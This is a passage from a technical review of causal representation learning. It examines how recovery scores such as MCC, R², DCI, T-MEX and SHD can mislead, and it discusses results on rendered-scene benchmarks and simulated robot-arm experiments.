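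The clue depends on the choice of units, which is arbitrary. A length has a million times the variance in millimetres that it has in metres. When Reisach and colleagues rescaled every variable to a variance of one, the simple method did no better than putting the variables in a random order, and NOTEARS did far worse than before. In the protein dataset from 2005, varsortability was 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so success on the benchmarks was little evidence that a method would work on that data.

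Rescaling does not remove the pattern completely. In a chain where each variable equals the previous one plus independent noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlations between neighbours are about 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87, rising because each variable inherits a larger share of its variance from the one before. Rescaling does not change these correlations, so they still tend to rise in the causal direction. Reisach and colleagues showed that a rule based on this tendency can orient a chain correctly more often than chance.

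The shortcut does not carry over to CRL in its original form. The true latent variances tend to grow from cause to effect in these simulations. With the ranges that Buchholz and colleagues use, if a variable without causes is the only cause of another, the effect has the larger variance with a probability of about 0.88. But the learner cannot access those variances, because the scale of each latent variable is arbitrary. Sorting the measurements by their variances would not help either, because each measurement mixes several latent variables.

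Once a method has separated the latent variables, however, it can recover some of the clue to the causal order. If the estimates are correct up to scale, the correlations between them have the right size and will still tend to rise along a chain. The interventions can also make the variances comparable again. Suppose the two lamps have variances of 1 and 2 in the undisturbed system, and a hard intervention on each gives it a variance of 4. The ratio of the undisturbed variance to the variance under intervention is 1/4 for the first lamp and 1/2 for the second, whatever units the learner has chosen. If a benchmark draws all the intervention variances from the same range, this ratio will tend to grow along the causal order, for the same reason that the raw variance does.

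These clues cannot help a method separate the latent variables, so they are no reason to doubt a high MCC. They might be a reason to doubt the SHD. Hard interventions identify the arrows without these clues, but a method with limited data could still use them to orient some arrows, and the pattern would disappear in a laboratory, where one experiment may be much stronger than the next. Buchholz and colleagues included the effect of varsortability in their additional experiments. Reisach and colleagues recommend reporting their simple method's score in every benchmark. For latent variables, the equivalent would be to sort the recovered variables by the ratio of variances, regress each one on its predecessors, and publish the resulting SHD next to that of the method under test.

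## How recovery is scored, and when the scores mislead

In a simulation, researchers know the true latent values, but they still have to condense thousands of true and estimated values into a few numbers. Joshi and colleagues searched the main machine-learning venues from 2020 to 2025 for work on CRL and nonlinear ICA, and found 62 papers. Of these, 25 relied on the MCC, nine on R² and two on the DCI score. The three scores support different claims, and the MCC is unreliable when the latent variables are correlated, as causes and their effects usually are.

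### Matching each variable with one estimate

*ICE-BeeM* (2020), a paper on identifiable neural networks, sets out how to calculate the MCC:

1. Compute the correlation between every latent variable and every estimate.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing with the largest total correlation, ignoring signs.
3. Average the correlations over the pairs.

For d latent variables and d estimates, this gives

MCC = (1/d) × max over pairings π of Σ |corr(Zi, Ẑπ(i))|.

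The MCC suits recovery up to order and scale when it uses the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Only linear transformations of a single variable leave this version unchanged, although *ICE-BeeM* says that any transformation does. For example, if Z is standard normal, its correlation with Z³ is 0.77, even though Z³ counts as element-wise recovery of Z. The Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, is 1 in this case and is better suited to element-wise recovery. Von Kügelgen and colleagues reported the Pearson version and found almost identical results with Spearman. They call the MCC a proxy for element-wise recovery, while *ICE-BeeM* treats a high MCC as proof of it.

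A small example shows why "proxy" is the better word. Suppose two latent variables have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and an encoder returns

Ẑ1 = Z1 + 0.5 Z2 and Ẑ2 = Z2 + 0.5 Z1.

Each estimate is a mixture, so the encoder has not recovered the variables element-wise. The correlation between Z1 and Ẑ1 is (1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ), and by symmetry this is also the MCC.

| Correlation between the latent variables | MCC |
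|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.71 (the two lamps, rescaled to variance 1) | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |

The encoder is the same in every row. When Z1 and Z2 rise and fall together, adding half of one to the other produces a mixture that still correlates strongly with its main ingredient. Joshi and colleagues derive the general formula and show that the MCC of such a mixture approaches 1 as the correlation between Z1 and Z2 approaches 1 or −1. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* but overstate it by giving the score of a linear mixture as exactly 1, which holds only in that limit.

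The MCC can be high even when the encoder has lost a variable. If both outputs are Z1 + Z2, then Z1 and Z2 can't be recovered separately. But if the two variables have equal variance and correlation ρ, the MCC is still √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.71 for independent variables and 0.97 at a correlation of 0.9.

*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) argues that a good score should change with the correlation between latent variables, because the other variables mixed into an estimate are themselves strongly correlated with the one it should track. That is reasonable if the encoder will only be used on similar data. But once an experimenter sets the green light independently of the red, an estimate of green that contains some red is wrong, and on those pictures the encoder in the example would score 0.89. In a simulation, researchers can compute the MCC on test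 data with independent latent variables, which removes the inflation caused by correlation.

*ICE-BeeM* also uses the MCC on real images, where the true latent variables are unknown, by comparing the variables learned in two training runs that started from different random settings. The score then measures only how similar the two sets of learned variables are, and both runs could learn the same wrong variables.

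### Predicting the latent variables from the estimates

To calculate R², we fit a predictor of each latent variable from all the estimates and test it on new data:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the latent variable).

R² is usually averaged over the latent variables. With a linear predictor, it is suitable for testing recovery up to an affine map. With a flexible predictor, it is suitable for testing block recovery, or any other claim that the estimates contain the right information in some form. Li and colleagues, for example, use the MCC to test their theorem about separate variables and R² to test their theorem about subspaces.

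In the example above, Z1 = (4/3)Ẑ1 − (2/3)Ẑ2, so a linear predictor has an R² of 1 whatever the correlation. This score correctly shows that the encoder has lost no information, but it doesn't measure whether the variables are separate.

The problem remains even when we use one estimate at a time. Suppose an encoder returns a perfect copy of the first lamp, Z1, and we use it to predict the second, Z2 = Z1 + e2. The R² is 0.5, because half of the variance of Z2 comes from Z1. Someone who treated R² as a measure of contamination would wrongly conclude that the estimate contained some of Z2. Yao and colleagues note that R² measures predictability, not identifiability.

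The DCI scores (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) use the fitted predictors to ask which estimates matter for which variables. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, give the procedure:

1. Fit a predictor of each latent variable from all the estimates.
2. Record how much the predictor of Zj relies on Ẑi as an importance Rij, scaled so that the importances for each latent variable sum to 1.
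3. For each estimate, convert its importances into proportions across the d latent variables, and compute Di = 1 − H, where H is the entropy of the proportions with logarithms to base d.
4. Average the Di, weighting each estimate by its share of the total importance.

The disentanglement score Di is 1 if estimate i is useful for predicting only one latent variable, and 0 if it is equally important for predicting all of them. Completeness applies the same calculation in the other direction, to test whether predicting each latent variable relies on a single estimate. Informativeness is the accuracy of these predictions.

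Eastwood and colleagues prove that if all three scores equal 1 and there are as many estimates as latent variables, the encoder has recovered the variables element-wise. If the predictor is linear and every variable has variance 1, only the order and the signs remain unknown. The nonlinear version of the proof requires that the predictor ignore any estimate with zero importance. Some popular measures of importance violate this requirement, because an estimate that sometimes helps the prediction and sometimes hurts it can have an average contribution of zero.

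For the mixed encoder, the weights 4/3 and −2/3 give proportions of 2/3 and 1/3, so the disentanglement score is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08 at every correlation. DCI therefore detects the mixing, but it also penalizes slight mixing heavily. If the encoder returned Z1 + 0.1 Z2 and Z2 + 0.1 Z1, disentanglement would be only 0.56, while the MCC would be 0.995 even for independent variables. An encoder with an MCC of 0.99 can thus still have 10% contamination, and one with a low DCI score may still be useful.

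Averaging can also hide mixing that affects only a few variables. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) trained models on images in which two factors were correlated. The standard scores, averaged over all factors, showed no clear trend as the correlation grew. When the researchers recomputed the scores for the correlated pair alone, DCI tracked the mixing, but the others showed weak trends or none.

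### Scoring encoders whose faults are known

When a trained encoder gets a surprising score, the problem may lie in the encoder or in the score. To avoid this ambiguity, Joshi and colleagues used fixed transformations instead of trained encoders. They drew latent variables from a known distribution and rescaled each one or mixed them with a matrix, for example, so they knew exactly what each encoder had recovered. Most experiments used 1,000 samples and five latent variables and averaged over five random seeds. Others had up to 20 latent variables, 200 outputs or 10,000 samples.

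They tested whether each score has four properties.

| Desired property | MCC | R² | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by correlation between latent variables | no | yes | partly |
| Falls when information is lost, but not when only a redundant variable is missing | no | partly | partly |
| Unaffected by extra outputs when recovery is equally good | no | no | no |
| Near zero for random outputs | no | yes | partly |

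Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated variables. R² suits a claim of affine recovery, but it cannot replace the MCC as evidence of element-wise recovery, because it is 1 for any invertible linear mixture of the variables. If an encoder loses information, R² also depends on the correlation between the variables. For the encoder that returns Z1 + Z2 twice, R² rises from 0.5 when the variables are independent to 0.95 when their correlation is 0.9.

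The most serious failure is that an encoder can lose most of the latent variables and still get a perfect or near-perfect score. Suppose there are ten independent latent variables and the encoder returns one perfectly and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues found that the MCC is 1, because they average over matched pairs and there is only one. Dividing by the number of latent variables instead would give 0.1. They also prove that DCI disentanglement approaches 1 as the sample grows, because no output helps to predict the nine lost variables, so they get no weight in the average.

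That proof depends on how one scales the importances. Eastwood and colleagues require the importances for each latent variable, even a lost one, to sum to 1. The single output then gets full importance for all ten variables, and disentanglement is 0 instead of 1. In simulations by Joshi and colleagues, the score did fall steadily as they removed variables. Informativeness would be only about 0.1 under any convention, so publishing all three DCI scores is safest.

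The true number of latent variables is often unknown, so researchers may give the encoder more outputs than it needs, which can also distort the scores. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark built from simulated scenes, matches each latent variable to its best output and ignores the rest. But an encoder may divide one variable among several outputs, for example by returning the sine and cosine of an angle, which determine the angle only together. In the tests by Joshi and colleagues, the MCC of such encoders fell from about 0.85 with two outputs per variable to about 0.65 with ten, although every variable was still recoverable. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1 for these encoders. For linear mixtures, however, it rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of outputs grew from 1.5 to ten times the number of variables, although the outputs were as entangled as before.

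Random outputs can also get a high MCC, because the matching step picks out the largest chance correlations. Joshi and colleagues measured the MCC of pure noise with as many outputs as latent variables. It was about 0.3 with ten samples per output, 0.83 with two and 0.95 with one. They advise against relying on the MCC unless there are more than ten samples per output, and recommend publishing a random encoder's score for comparison.

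The ratio is only a rough guide, however. Their own approximation for the chance score, with m outputs and n samples, is

√(2 ln m / n),

which is 0.48 for 10 outputs and 20 samples but 0.08 for 1,000 outputs and 2,000 samples. (They found that it underestimates the chance score in small samples.) For ten outputs and 10,000 samples, as in a typical synthetic test of CRL, it is 0.02. Chance matches therefore cannot explain the high scores in those tests, though correlation between the latent variables could have raised them.

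### When a physical law makes a variable redundant

Joshi and colleagues illustrate redundancy with an electric circuit that has four latent variables: temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Resistance depends on temperature, R = R0(1 + αT), where R0 and α are constants, and Ohm's law gives V = IR. Only two of the four can vary freely. An encoder that returns just T and I keeps all the information, because one can calculate R from T and then V from I and R. An encoder that returns T and R also has two outputs, but one cannot calculate I or V from them.

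The MCC, averaged over matched pairs, is 1 for both encoders. R² is more informative because a predictor can learn to compute R from T. In tests with ten latent variables, R² and DCI stayed near 1 when the encoder omitted a variable that was the cube of another. But when the omitted variable depended on two others jointly, as voltage does, both scores fell as if the encoder had lost information.

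Joshi and colleagues conclude that no current score detects this kind of redundancy. R² could detect it in principle, because V is an exact function of T and I, so a good enough predictor would reach an R² of 1. In practice the fitted predictor falls short, so a low R² can mean either that a variable is missing or that it is hard to compute.

Redundant latent variables can also lower the score of a perfect encoder. If one latent variable is the cube of another and the encoder returns both, a flexible model can predict either variable from either output. The importances then spread over both outputs, and DCI disentanglement falls below 1. Most CRL theorems exclude such exact relationships by assuming that every latent variable has its own random term, but researchers who choose variables from physics may well include variables related in this way.

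### Testing what each estimate depends on

Yao and colleagues propose a score that takes the correlation between latent variables into account. They treat each estimate as a measurement of certain latent variables. A theorem or an intended use determines which ones, and the resulting list is the measurement model. Their score, T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity), counts how often the data disagree with the list:

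1. For each estimate Ẑj and each latent variable Zi, test whether Ẑj is independent of Zi once all the other latent variables are held fixed.
2. Record a dependence wherever the test rejects independence.
3. Count the pairs for which the recorded result differs from the measurement model. A perfect score is 0.

In the two-variable example, Ẑ1 should depend only on Z1. With Z1 held fixed, Z1 + 0.5 Z2 still varies with Z2, so the test should find a dependence that the model forbids. The same happens with Ẑ2, and T-MEX is 2 whatever the correlation, provided that the sample is large enough. A perfect encoder does not always score 0, because tests make mistakes. If the tests wrongly reject independence at a rate α and detect real dependences at a rate β, the expected score is at most

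α × (number of absent dependences) + (1 − β) × (number of real ones).

Yao and colleagues simulated five causal variables, three of them latent, and trained encoders to isolate Z1. They compared a fully trained encoder, one trained for only 51 steps, and a copy of the fully trained encoder with 0.2 Z2 − 0.1 Z3 added to its output. The table gives averages over 50 datasets of 4,096 samples each. Each R² measures how well an encoder's single estimate predicts one latent variable.

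| Encoder | T-MEX | R², Z1 | R², Z2 | R², Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Fully trained, then contaminated | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

R² is misleading here because the contaminated estimate, where Z2 and Z3 were added, has a lower R² for those variables than the clean estimate does. T-MEX ranks the encoders correctly. It also tracked the error when Yao and colleagues used each estimate to adjust for Z1 in calculating the effect of one observed variable on another.

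Their second test used 44 videos of groups of three ants from a randomized experiment on grooming. They trained 2,400 classifiers to detect grooming, and tested whether a classifier's output still depended on the treatment when the true behaviour was the same. Even an accurate classifier can fail this test if it makes more mistakes for treated ants than for untreated ones, which would bias the estimated effect of the treatment. Among classifiers with an accuracy above 80%, those that passed had a smaller average error in the estimated effect (p = 0.0047). All the classifiers used the same videos, so they are not independent and the p-value probably overstates the evidence.

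T-MEX, like the MCC, requires the true latent values. It counts dependences without measuring their size, so a contamination of 1% and one of 50% can get the same score. The test will flag even a trivial contamination if the sample is large enough, but may miss a serious one if the sample is small, especially when the latent variables are strongly correlated. If Z1 and Z2 have a correlation of 0.9, holding Z1 fixed leaves only 19% of the variance of Z2 to test with.

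Testing conditional independence is also hard in principle, because for continuous variables no test can both control false alarms and detect every kind of dependence, according to a proof by Shah and Peters that Yao and colleagues cite. The test Yao and colleagues chose checks only whether the average of one variable changes, and it relies on accurate estimates of that average. In the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, T-MEX returned no value for the smallest sample sizes and needed roughly 500 samples to be trustworthy. They rate it as only partly robust to correlation, and it failed their tests for redundant variables and extra outputs. Redundancy is a problem in the circuit because holding the resistance fixed also fixes the temperature, so the test cannot reveal that an estimate tracks temperature.

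### Counting wrong arrows

To calculate the SHD, we match the estimates to the latent variables, usually with the pairing from the MCC, and then count the arrows we would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the estimated graph into the true one. *Differentiable Structure Learning and Causal Discovery for General Binary Data* (2025) follows this definition, but its data cannot determine the direction of every arrow, so it compares classes of indistinguishable graphs instead of single graphs. Soft interventions in a linear system require a similar adjustment because they identify only which variables are ancestors of which.

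A structural Hamming distance (SHD) means little unless you know how many arrows the true graph has. If 100 arrows exist among 10,000 possible ones, an empty graph is "99% accurate", as *Large-scale empirical validation of Bayesian Network structure learning algorithms with noisy data* (2020) points out. *Open problems in causal structure learning* (2023) compared graphs learned from UK COVID-19 data with a 37-arrow graph that the researchers had drawn from human knowledge. An empty graph would have had an SHD of 37, better than most of the learned graphs.

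Errors with the same SHD can also have very different consequences. Suppose the true graph is Z1 → Z2 → Z3. Adding an arrow from Z1 to Z3 adds one to the SHD, but with enough data the arrow's estimated strength is zero and predictions stay correct. Reversing the arrow between Z1 and Z2 also adds one, but the graph wrongly implies that an intervention on Z1 affects nothing else. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (2013) therefore proposes a distance based on whether a graph gives the right effects of interventions.

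In CRL, a correct graph can also connect the wrong variables. Under soft interventions, Z2 + cZ1 can replace Z2 for almost any number c, and the arrow from Z1 remains, so the SHD is zero. Yao and colleagues generated 100 systems with three variables and replaced the first with a mixture of the first two. A standard algorithm still found the correct graph in 77 of them. The noise in these systems was very small compared with the causal effects, so the 77% may not be typical.

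### Which score supports which claim

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Recovery up to an affine map | R² near 1 for every latent variable, using a linear predictor |
| Recovery of a block | R² near 1 for every member of the block, using a flexible predictor and only the block's estimates, plus tests that find no dependence on variables outside it |
| Element-wise recovery up to scale | Pearson MCC near 1 on test data with independent latent variables, or all three DCI scores near 1 with a linear predictor |
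| Element-wise recovery up to one-variable maps | The same, with the Spearman correlation or a flexible predictor |
| Recovery of the graph | SHD near zero and far below that of an empty graph, plus evidence of element-wise recovery |

How strong a claim researchers need depends on how they will use the estimates. Yao and colleagues show that any invertible function of a confounder, a common cause of a treatment and its outcome, is enough to adjust for it. If there are several confounders, their estimates may even remain mixed together. But if the treatment and outcome are latent, their arbitrary scales matter. If the estimated treatment is 2 times the true one and the estimated outcome is 10 times the true one, the MCC is still 1, but the estimated effect is five times too large.

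## Tests on rendered scenes and simulated robots

A rendering program turns a list of numbers, such as the position of a lamp and the size of a ball, into a picture. As in the synthetic tests above, researchers choose the latent variables and the graph, but geometry and optics determine the mixing function. Objects cast shadows and hide one another, so rendered pictures also test the assumption that different latent values never produce the same measurement.

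The causal graph of a simulator is known because programmers wrote every arrow in it, whereas labels on photographs do not supply a graph. *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data* (Sadeghi and Abd Almageed, 2026) describes how researchers use CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes. One common version has four variables (gender, smiling, open eyes and open mouth) and a graph that researchers assumed. The graph implies that gender and smiling are independent. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues found that they are not, so they selected a subset of photographs in which the two are independent, to make the data fit the graph in this respect.

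Simulators are also simpler than real systems. Unless the programmer adds noise, the same latent values always give the same picture, so X = f(Z) holds exactly, which never happens with a real camera. Only the causes the programmer included can affect the scene. *CausalVerse*, the largest of the benchmarks below, acknowledges that its pictures have no sensor noise and that its handcrafted graphs may miss the complexity of real systems.

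### Small scenes with few variables

The early rendered datasets had few variables. Pendulum and Flow, which came with the 2021 method CausalVAE, have four each. In Pendulum, the angle of a pendulum and the position of a light determine the length and position of a shadow. Causal3DIdent, also from 2021, has about 277,000 pictures and ten latent variables, with a uniform background and a single light source. CausalCircuit, from *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022), combines a simulated robot arm with a digital circuit and has four latent variables. In the same year, Lippe and colleagues moved to image sequences with CITRIS, a method that must be given the variables each intervention targeted.

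These datasets are still used. For example, *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) checks its identifiability theorem on Causal3DIdent because the dataset includes the true latent values.

Sadeghi and Abd Almageed argue that such data are too simple. They want every dataset to contain a chain (A → B → C), a fork (A ← B → C) and a collider (A → B ← C), because each produces different patterns of dependence. Pendulum has no chain, Flow has no fork, and neither has a confounder. Two newer datasets of rendered shadows also lack confounders. Some of their other objections are weaker. For example, they reject an arrow from age to baldness in CelebA because some young people are bald, but a cause does not have to determine its effect.

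They also trained three models on Pendulum. CausalVAE, which learns from labels for the causal variables, produced the estimates most strongly associated statistically with the true variables, scoring 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary variational autoencoder scored 0.41 and a conditional one scored 0.43. But CausalVAE ranked last on a different measure of disentanglement, and its reconstructed pictures had an average pixel error of 0.135, about 11 times that of the conditional autoencoder.

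Sadeghi and Abd Almageed respond to such conflicts by combining all the measures into a single score. This may help somebody who wants to generate pictures, but it would be worse than separate measures for judging whether a method has found the causes, because a method that mixes the variables could still score well by producing sharp pictures.

The same paper reviews existing implementations for reproducibility and identifies gaps. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed require that the code behind published results be public and that repeated runs perform consistently with the original report. Their own results show why one run isn't enough, since the ordinary autoencoder's association score of 0.41 had a spread of ±0.15, more than a third of the score.

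### Larger scenes in *CausalVerse*

*CausalVerse* (October 2025) contains 24 scenes in four domains: people in rooms, physical processes, robots and city traffic. It has about 200,000 pictures and 140,000 videos, and the number of latent variables ranges from three to more than 100. In the physics and robot scenes, the arrows in the causal graphs follow physical laws, and in the traffic scenes they follow social rules such as stopping at red lights. The graphs for the pictures of people are arbitrary designs, according to the paper itself.

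Users can also change a single mechanism in the simulator, as the theorems require. In a scene with a falling object, for example, they can set gravity to half or one and a half times its normal strength without changing anything else. By contrast, moving a person from a living room to a shop changes the background and lighting but none of the mechanisms behind the person's appearance.

The main comparison uses three physical scenes, each of which condenses a process into a single picture:

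- Ball on the Slope: a ball rolls across a table, slows down through friction and climbs a ramp.
- Cylinder Spring: a cylinder rests on a spring and compresses it.
- Light Refraction: a beam of light bends as it enters a mixture of ink and water.

*CausalVerse* compares four methods with a supervised model trained on the true latent values. Sufficient Change uses differences between domains, Mechanism Sparsity searches for a sparse graph, Multiview searches for what several views share, and Contrastive Learning trains an encoder by comparing samples. The last row of the table is a calculation explained below, not a result from the paper.

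| Method | MCC, ball | MCC, spring | MCC, refraction | Average MCC | Average R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Only the freely varying causes | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | – |

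No unsupervised method reached an average MCC of 0.6, although three had an average R² above 0.8. The encoders of those three kept most of the information about the latent variables but did not separate them. The supervised scores show that the pictures contain enough information for a higher MCC.

The data did not meet the methods' assumptions. Sufficient Change requires at least 2n + 1 domains for n latent variables, which means seven for the refraction scene and 15 for the ball, but there were only four views. Mechanism Sparsity requires sparse graphs, but nothing ensured that the graphs were sparse. *CausalVerse* also says that Multiview and Contrastive Learning are meant to recover only blocks of variables. This is odd for Contrastive Learning, because the paper *CausalVerse* cites for that method, by Buchholz and colleagues, proves that each variable can be recovered from hard interventions.

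Most theorems exclude systems with redundant latent variables, which can be calculated from the others, like the voltage in the electric circuit. Three simulated scenes have such variables, a further mismatch that the paper does not list. In Ball on the Slope, the simulator draws only three of the seven latent variables freely: the ball's starting speed, its roughness and the angle of the ramp. Formulas then fix two friction coefficients, the speed at the foot of the ramp and the distance climbed. The spring scene has three free variables out of five, and the refraction scene has two out of three.

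This makes the MCC hard to interpret. Suppose an encoder recovers the free variables perfectly and its other outputs are constant. It has lost no information, but if all the listed variables enter the score, its MCC is only 3/7, 3/5 and 2/3 in the three scenes (the last row). Sufficient Change came within about 0.015 of each value. This may be a coincidence, because many sets of correlations have the same average. Publishing the correlation for each variable would show whether it is. Until then, an average below 0.6 is evidence that the methods did not return every listed variable, but weaker evidence that they failed to find the independent causes.

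In one study, five methods for time series had MCCs between 0.17 and 0.25 on videos of a falling object and a robot, so they recovered the individual latent variables poorly. R² was between 0.49 and 0.65, which means that the learned representations also contained incomplete information about those variables.

*CausalVerse* also tests methods that are given the wrong information about domains. On the pictures of people, using one room instead of four slightly lowered the scores of Sufficient Change, to an MCC of 0.32. With four rooms but incorrect room labels, its R² fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average. A laboratory that mislabels its experimental conditions could have the same problem.

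In the one test that satisfied an assumption, *CausalVerse* generated a new version of the spring scene with 40,040 pictures and enough views to meet Sufficient Change. The MCC clearly improved. This fits the theory, but the test covers one method and one scene, and exact formulas still link the variables in the new version.

Scores on this benchmark also depend on choices that have little to do with causality. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) kept the causal constraints fixed and changed only the training objective used alongside them. An objective that pulls matching pairs together scored higher than one that sorts the representations into clusters. A low score can therefore result from a poor training objective or from a failure of the causal method.

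### Recovering a robot's joint angles without labels

A robot arm is a good test for interventions because its joints can be moved separately. In the 2026 paper that contains the block-recovery theorem described earlier, Acartürk and colleagues tried to recover six joint angles of a simulated Franka Panda arm from pictures. They fixed the seventh joint, the lighting and the background. They used two cameras because three of the joints move the arm towards or away from a camera, and a joint that stays hidden from view cannot be recovered.

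Their first experiment satisfies all six of the usual conditions on the data. They sampled 10,000 poses and, for each pose, made two hard interventions on every joint, drawing a new angle from one of two distributions with different averages. With two cameras this gives 26 pictures per pose and 260,000 in total. The method has three stages:

1. Train an autoencoder to compress each picture from 128 × 128 pixels to an 8 × 8 grid of features, because estimating scores for every pixel would be expensive.
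2. For each joint, train a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of intervention. The gradient of its log-odds estimates the score difference.
3. Train a second autoencoder on the features, with a penalty unless the score difference is confined to a single coordinate.

The comparison is with RoboPEPP, a supervised method for estimating a robot's pose. It first trained on all the pictures without labels, then on the joint angles for part of the dataset. The table converts the published errors to root-mean-square errors in degrees.

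| Method | Joint 1 | Joint 2 | Joint 3 | Joint 4 | Joint 5 | Joint 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRL, no labels in training | 16.5 | 7.0 | 26.7 | 10.7 | 25.5 | 16.2 |
| RoboPEPP, 1% of labels | 21.1 | 11.3 | 27.9 | 13.2 | 28.8 | 25.6 |
| RoboPEPP, 5% of labels | 15.7 | 7.5 | 21.0 | 8.9 | 22.4 | 16.3 |
| RoboPEPP, 10% of labels | 9.9 | 5.7 | 15.4 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 14.4 |
| RoboPEPP, all labels | 3.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

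On joints 1, 2 and 6, CRL trained without labels performed about as well as RoboPEPP trained with 5% of the labels. It did worse on the other joints. Five per cent is about 6,500 labelled poses, so CRL avoids a substantial amount of labelling. But it recovered joint 3 poorly. The correlation between that joint's true and estimated angles was 0.63 and the error was 27 degrees, which together imply that always guessing the average angle would give an error of about 35 degrees. Acartürk and colleagues attribute the problem to the classifiers, which had more difficulty distinguishing the interventions on joints 3 and 5.

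The method also had help that a laboratory might lack. The learner knew how many joints varied and which two datasets belonged to the same joint. Each joint had its own second autoencoder, so the scores do not come from one representation that separates all six. Before scoring, Acartürk and colleagues used 1,000 labelled samples to fit a scale and an offset for each estimate. This calibration is reasonable because no theorem could recover the units, and using only 100 labelled samples made little difference. They also used the true angles of joint 4 to compare training settings such as the learning rate, and without labels they would have needed another way to choose these settings.

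In this experiment the joint angles were independent, so the causal graph had no arrows to find. In another version, Acartürk and colleagues linked the joints by a linear causal model in which, for example, joint 3 equals 0.88 times joint 2 plus noise. The errors fell for most joints. For joint 5, the error fell from 25.5 to 12.9 degrees, but the correlation rose only from 0.68 to 0.74. This error fell mainly because joint 5 varied less, with a standard deviation of about 19 degrees instead of 35.

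The error for joint 3 fell from 26.7 to 18.7 degrees and its correlation rose to 0.79. This seems to have happened because joints 2 and 3 were now correlated, which improves the score of an estimate that mixes them, and not because the model separated them better. On a test set with a separate distribution for each joint, the error for joint 3 was 28.1 degrees, compared with 28.0 for the model trained on independent joints. Acartürk and colleagues scored only the angles in these tests, not the causal graph.

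They also altered the test pictures in ways a real camera might. Covering a 32 × 32-pixel square raised the error for joint 2 from 7.0 to 9.1 degrees. Darkening the pictures by 20% had little effect on most joints but clearly reduced the correlations for joints 5 and 6. Both checks are useful, but neither reproduces the random noise of a sensor.

### From separate pictures to robot video

The second experiment by Acartürk and colleagues deliberately violates the conditions. A controller moves the arm from a starting pose to a goal, and every frame becomes training data. In each of six environments, one joint's goal is at least 0.5 radians (29 degrees) from its starting angle, while the other joints' goals are within 0.05 radians of theirs. Successive frames are nearly identical, every movement involves several joints, and no dataset shows the system undisturbed.

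Without undisturbed data, the method cannot estimate the score differences in the theorem. Acartürk and colleagues instead train each classifier to distinguish the first half of a movement from the second, and call the result an empirical proxy. They give the method the number of variables in the block, which is six. The encoder has up to 32 outputs, and they designate six of these as the block and penalize any score difference that appears in the others.

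The table shows how well a flexible predictor could recover the joint angles from the six designated outputs alone and from all the outputs. Fitting the predictor required 1,000 labelled samples.

| Outputs | Weight of the penalty | R², six designated outputs | R², all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 50 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
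| 32 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

With 32 outputs, the penalty raised the R² of the designated block from 0.23 to 0.61 but reduced the information in the encoder as a whole from 0.77 to 0.67. The result depended little on the number of outputs and was almost the same when two joints moved in each environment instead of one. All these figures come from a single random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown.

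The increase from 0.23 to 0.61 is less impressive than it looks. Without the penalty, nothing makes an autoencoder put the joint angles into those six outputs rather than the other 26. The block also contains all six joints, the only things that vary in the scene, so there are no other latent variables to separate it from. A more informative baseline would be an ordinary autoencoder with exactly six outputs, which would have to put everything it kept into them. The smallest encoder that Acartürk and colleagues tested had eight. The experiment shows that the penalty can concentrate information in chosen outputs even when the data break the theorem's conditions, but it does not test whether the method can separate the joints from other causes or from one another.

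### Learning the graph when the variables have labels

In *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) aim to use labelled data to find the causal graph behind a picture and predict the effects of new interventions. Each training picture from the undisturbed system is labelled with the true value of every variable, such as the tilt of each domino in a row. After an intervention, the learner receives the new picture, the name of the target variable and its verified value, meaning the value it actually reached.

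This problem is much easier than CRL without labels, because the labels fix the number of variables, their identities and their units before any intervention. The instrument is no longer an unknown that could hide or imitate an arrow, as it did for the two lamps. The remaining problem is close to ordinary causal discovery, except that a neural network estimates the variables with some error.

The method trains an encoder on the labels, then freezes it. It uses the verified values to fit, for each variable, an increasing function that corrects the encoder's readings. Conditional independence tests on undisturbed data suggest which variables are connected, and further interventions determine the direction of each connection. Finally, the method fits each variable as a function of its direct causes.

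A controlled test measured the contribution of interventions in a scene with seven variables, including a pusher, four dominoes and a bell. In three runs with the same encoder and calibration, either 1,800 or 3,600 extra interventional records were enough to recover the true graph, while the same number of extra undisturbed records left six connections without a direction. This agrees with the theory. Choosing the intervention targets cleverly saved no data compared with taking them in turn.

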